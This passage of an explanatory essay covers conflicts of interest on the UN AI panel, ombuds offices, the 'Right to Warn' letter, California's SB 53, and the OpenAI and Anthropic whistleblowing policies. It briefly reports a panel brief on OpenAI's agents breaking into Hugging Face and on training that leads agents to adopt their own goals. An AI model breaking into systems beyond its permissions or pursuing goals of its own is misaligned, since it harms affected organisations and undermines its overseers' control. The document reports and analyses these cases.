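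The roster also shows links to industry. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke counted four members who worked mainly for large American technology companies. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) named two of them, Joelle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft. These ties became more important in September, when the panel published a brief on how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Google competes with OpenAI, and Microsoft owns a large stake in it. Readers can see these ties from the members' affiliations, but they can't tell whether Barral or Tadesse helped write the brief or withdrew from it.

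In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the UN panel had named its funders but published no declarations of individual members' interests. The funders were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money came from the technology industry. The panel had not disclosed how much each gave or on what conditions. Tucker and colleagues stressed that these omissions were not evidence that anyone had captured the panel.

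### The September report on funding ties

On 25 September, four days after the brief came out, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had "close ties to donors" who had financed the AI companies it was assessing. Published names make such an investigation much easier. For example, the UN roster lists the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, as co-president of LawZero, an AI safety nonprofit. From there, anyone can find in a few minutes that LawZero's early donors included Jaan Tallinn, who had also led an investment round in Anthropic.

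Receiving research funding from a donor who has invested in an AI company is a weaker tie than owning shares in the company or working for it. Many donors who worry about AI have made such investments, and a panel that excluded everyone they fund would lose a lot of expertise. Readers should still know about the tie, because a member may hesitate to offend someone who pays for their research.

The headline's claim that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" could mean that members had declared interests and the UN was managing them, as its rules require, or that the UN accepted that those interests had compromised the panel's work. The UN's public statements do not support the second reading. The UN's *FAQ* says members must disclose anything that could create a conflict, and presents this as a safeguard of the panel's independence. The press release for the brief, the UN's *Key Risk Factors for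 AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), calls the members independent experts and says the UN does not review or approve their findings. Neither document lists any member's interests or mentions a recusal. The UN does not appear to have published a detailed reply to the report.

The brief itself also does not seem biased towards the companies. According to the press release, the panel found that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked" and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. Neither finding would have pleased a donor hoping to protect an investment in AI. However, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel was too lenient on OpenAI because it treated the break-in as a failure of the model's alignment instead of the company's conduct. They also criticised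 the panel's "structural opacity".

Bengio and other members may have framed the brief this way because they sincerely think misaligned AI is the greater danger. Readers can use a list of donors to decide where to look more closely, but not to determine whether the members would have written the brief differently with other funding. As in the dispute over the University of Washington's animal committee, publishing the names led to an allegation that outsiders could not settle without more information.

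### Publishing interests as well as names

Other scientific bodies handle members' interests in several ways. Tucker and colleagues' July article describes three:

| Organisation | What happens to members' declarations |
|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Anyone can search a database of individual forms |
| World Health Organization | It discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports |
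| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | A standing committee reviews them in confidence |

Tucker and colleagues want the AI panel to publish full declarations and set up a standing conflict-of-interest committee with rules for recusal. They argue that disclosure alone doesn't oblige anyone to act on what it reveals. Oweke notes that the founding resolution doesn't say how the panel should set its procedures, so the panel may have to write such rules itself.

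The climate panel's method would be the easiest for an AI company to adopt, and it could work even if the public never learned the reviewers' names. But outsiders would have to trust the people checking the declarations, and the university case shows why they might not. The European agency's database lets outsiders check the declarations themselves, but members give up some financial privacy.

Attaching a short disclosure note to each decision would be a reasonable compromise. Tucker and colleagues' article ends with such a note, in which Virginia Dignum discloses that she sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel. The website's editor adds that the site has received money from the Omidyar Network. When an AI company releases a model, it could likewise state which reviewers had a relevant tie, what kind of tie it was and whether they withdrew.

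## Ombuds offices: a named officer and protected informants

Outsiders want reviewers' names so that they can check for expertise and conflicts of interest. An employee with a safety concern has a more immediate need to know who will read the complaint. Some universities, hospitals and companies meet this need by appointing an organisational ombuds, who listens to concerns in confidence, explains the options and can pass on a warning without revealing its source. The ombuds does not represent the employee or anyone else.

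AI companies tend to keep their internal reviewers' names private, while an employee who complains may have to give their name or enough detail to reveal it. An ombuds office does the opposite, since staff know who the ombuds is and the ombuds keeps their visits secret. The International Ombuds Association, a professional body, provides such an office for its own members. In *IOA Ombuds Annual Report 2025*, Smythe and Smith introduce themselves by name and invite members to contact either of them, so a member who distrusts one can go to the other.

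### How the four principles work

The International Ombuds Association expects every ombuds to be independent, impartial, informal and confidential. It overhauled its standards in 2022 and was seeking final comments on a clarified version in mid-2026, according to its *Clarifications to the IOA SOPs and Code of Ethics* (2026). The American Bar Association's *Resolution 503* (2026) puts the same four principles into a model law and urges every state to adopt it.

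To be independent, an ombuds reports to senior leaders and controls the office's staff and budget. The ombuds should not also be the compliance officer, who receives and investigates formal complaints. The bar association recommends that the office have access to its own lawyer and its own money for legal fees in case it faces the employer in court. But the employer still pays the ombuds, and the model law does not set a fixed term or limit dismissal.

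Impartiality means that the ombuds wants a fair process and does not take sides. The ombuds would help a researcher who thinks a model is dangerous to raise the concern, but would not argue the researcher's case. The ombuds must also have nothing to gain or lose from the outcome. This would be awkward at an AI company that pays its staff partly in shares, because an ombuds who held shares would profit from a successful launch.

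Because the office is informal, an ombuds makes no business decisions, conducts no formal investigations and takes no part in discipline. Visits are voluntary, and the employer can't require employees to make one before filing a formal complaint. Suppose an engineer tells the ombuds that a manager altered a test report. The ombuds could explain the formal channels or, with the engineer's permission, speak to the manager's superior. The ombuds could also suggest a review of test reports across every team, so that nobody learns who prompted it.

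Confidentiality covers calendars, phone logs and notes as well as the visitor's name. Ombuds keep no permanent records containing confidential information and routinely destroy what they have. The International Ombuds Association's *IOA Standards of Practice Revisions For Community January 2026* (2026) would limit this rule to information that identifies a person, which might let an office track a recurring problem for longer.

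An ombuds is supposed to resist giving evidence in court, but the law does not guarantee success. The model law would exempt ombuds from most demands for confidential information in any state that adopted it. In mid-2026 the International Ombuds Association (2026) announced a joint task force with the bar association to plan lobbying for the model law.

### Imminent harm and reports of trends

Under the model law, an ombuds may break confidentiality only if there seems to be "an imminent risk of serious harm", the visitor agrees, the law expressly requires it, or the ombuds has to answer a formal allegation of misconduct. Even then, the ombuds may disclose only as much as necessary.

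The harm exception would probably cover an employee's warning that the company was about to release a model without its safeguards against helping to make nerve agents. It fits less well if the employee thinks the company's system for monitoring its AI agents will fail within a year, because that danger may be just as serious but isn't imminent. The ombuds may also need a technical expert to judge the claim, and asking one could reveal who made it. A company could reduce the uncertainty by putting examples in the office's charter, so that visitors know in advance what the ombuds might have to disclose.

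Ombuds can also tell leaders about patterns without naming anyone. They might report that nine people from several teams complained in one year about pressure to shorten safety tests. Anonymity is harder to protect in a small team. If only four employees test models for biological risks, leaders who hear about complaints from that team have only four people to suspect. The ombuds may have to combine several teams' complaints or wait for more, and leaders can more easily ignore the vaguer report that results.

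### Whether an ombuds changes anything

There is little good evidence on how well ombuds offices work. Smythe and Smith report that more members used their service in 2025, but the increase could reflect greater trust, more trouble or better publicity. No controlled study seems to have compared similar organisations with and without an ombuds. Such a study would be difficult, partly because the offices destroy the notes that researchers would need.

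Figures on ordinary internal reporting are discouraging. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a nonprofit that advises employees of AI companies. Its *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites data from the US securities regulator showing that 75% of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported internally, as had 95% of those in documented retaliation cases. The 95% figure partly reflects the fact that most people start internally and that an employer can't easily punish someone it doesn't know has complained. But it still suggests why an employee might want a first conversation that managers never hear about.

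The main criticism of ombuds offices is that they can receive complaints without forcing any change, while the company cites the office as proof that it listens. Under the model law, telling the ombuds does not count as formally notifying the employer, so an employee might believe the company has received a warning when, legally, it has not. If executives ignore a report about a pattern of complaints, the ombuds cannot overrule them, and the duty of confidentiality limits what the ombuds can tell anyone else.

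An ombuds with the power to punish people would have to keep evidence, hear both sides and probably reveal who had complained, so frightened employees would stop coming. The association treats its four principles as inseparable, which is a good reason not to give the ombuds more power. Someone else must then be responsible for acting. At an AI company, the directors could promise to answer each of the ombuds's reports in writing and share the answers with staff.

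### The risk of writing to an unnamed reader

An employee who complains to a committee with unnamed members may be writing to the person the complaint is about. In the earlier example of eight unnamed members among forty senior staff, there is a 20% chance that a complaint about one of the forty is about a member. For a complaint about two of them, the chance that at least one is a member is 1 − (32/40 × 31/39), or about 36%.

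The real risk is probably higher, because the subject of a safety complaint and the committee's members are both likely to work on safety. The employee must also worry that the accused person has friends on the committee. Leaving the complaint unsigned only partly protects the employee. If just three people saw a test result, a manager who had concealed it could quickly guess who wrote the complaint.

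An internal roster would remove this risk. A company that didn't want to share the roster with all its staff could give it to an ombuds, who would, with the employee's permission, pass the complaint only to members it did not concern. The employee would then have to trust one person whose name and background were known.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), asking for safer ways to raise concerns. They argued that confidentiality agreements prevented staff from speaking, and that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because many of AI's risks were not yet illegal.

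Seven people signed by name and six anonymously. Five of the seven former OpenAI employees gave their names, but none of the four current ones did. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company to sign by name. Thirteen volunteers are too few to measure fear across the industry, but the pattern suggests that the anonymous signatories feared their employer more than publicity.

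Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

Saunders, who signed the letter by name, attached it to his testimony to the US Senate that September and told senators he had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to make responsible decisions about AGI by itself (Saunders, 2024). Senators could question him about this, but not an anonymous signatory.

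The signatories asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to support open discussion of those risks. They also wanted a "verifiably anonymous process" for taking concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. This would put concerns before people with the power to act, which a visit to an ombuds does not. In return, they accepted that staff should use such a process before going public once an adequate one existed, but wanted staff to remain free to go public until then.

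### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, which also makes large developers publish their safety frameworks, has given some employees part of what the letter asked for. Under the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), a large developer must:

- let covered employees report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act anonymously;
- update the person who made the report every month;
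- share reports and the company's responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

The law allows the company to withhold a report from an officer or director the report accuses, but does not require it to. The exception does not mention managers below that rank, one of whom might be handling the report. The company also does not have to tell staff who will read their reports.

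The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies other gaps. "Covered" employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it is unclear how many people that includes. Contractors and outside evaluators get no protection under the act. To count as catastrophic, a risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

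Employees may use the anonymous channel if they act in good faith, but the act protects them from retaliation only if they also have "reasonable cause" to believe what they report. A sincere employee with weak evidence could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under the act if the company identified and punished them. State fines for retaliation are at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for companies of this size.

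An employee's own lawsuit is a bigger threat. Once the employee shows that their report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But the act protects an internal report only if it goes to someone with authority over the employee, or to a covered colleague with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. An ombuds has no authority over staff and cannot investigate formally, so an employee who told only the ombuds might not be protected.

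### Who receives a report at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI first published its reporting policy in October 2024, after what Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* calls "a damaging public row" over its non-disclosure agreements. The current version, the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), encourages staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussions first. They can also go to the Compliance team or use an anonymous line that the team manages. The policy does not name anyone on the team.

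Compliance then reviews the concern with "relevant subject matter experts". It can conclude that the right people are already dealing with the matter, or refer it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the directors' Safety and Security Committee. The aim is to check that suitable people made the decision with enough information, which is easier to establish than whether they decided correctly. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation.

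OpenAI promises to confirm that there are no conflicts of interest before assigning a report of misconduct. The policy makes no such promise for safety concerns, though the experts Compliance consults may well have worked on the model in question. It is also hard to tell which procedure applies, because the policy lists failure to comply with OpenAI's safety framework as a safety concern but treats deliberate breaches of safety policy as misconduct. An employee often won't know whether a breach was deliberate.

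AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive from any leading AI company, but found no separate route for complaints about senior leaders and no details showing how independent Compliance is from them. The policy also omits SB 53's monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors, although AIWI noted that OpenAI may provide these in practice.

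OpenAI tells employees that they may report to government authorities without informing the company first, but its list of authorities does not include independent evaluators. That omission became more important after the company dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026 for reasons they dispute (Koch et al., 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*).

In December 2025, Anthropic published a narrower policy that covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of powerful models. According to AIWI, reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan, and complaints about that officer go to the company's president. Employees can report anonymously through an outside service.

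| Channel | Who receives a report | Recipient named? | If the report is about the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ombuds office | The ombuds | Yes | The ombuds withdraws |
| SB 53's minimum | Whoever the company chooses | Not required | Accused officers and directors need not receive it |
| OpenAI, safety concerns | Compliance, with experts | Team only | No separate route stated |
| Anthropic, breaches of its scaling policy | Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes, in December 2025 | It goes to the president |

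Anthropic's arrangement is closer to the ombuds model because an employee can find out who will read a report. But Kaplan co-founded the company, so he would not meet the ombuds association's standard of independence. An employee with a complaint about chief executive Dario Amodei would be sending it to Amodei's co-founder, and the alternative recipient, Daniela Amodei, is Dario's sister. An ombuds outside management could help such an employee decide whether to report internally or go to the attorney general.

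Outsiders still know little about how well either channel works. AIWI wants companies to publish how many reports they receive, how many are anonymous and how often people suffer retaliation. Anthropic has committed to monitoring its system and having outsiders review it, but AIWI found no commitment to publish the results regularly. The share of anonymous reports would be especially useful, because a high share could mean that employees don't trust the people who read their reports, even though they know who those people are.
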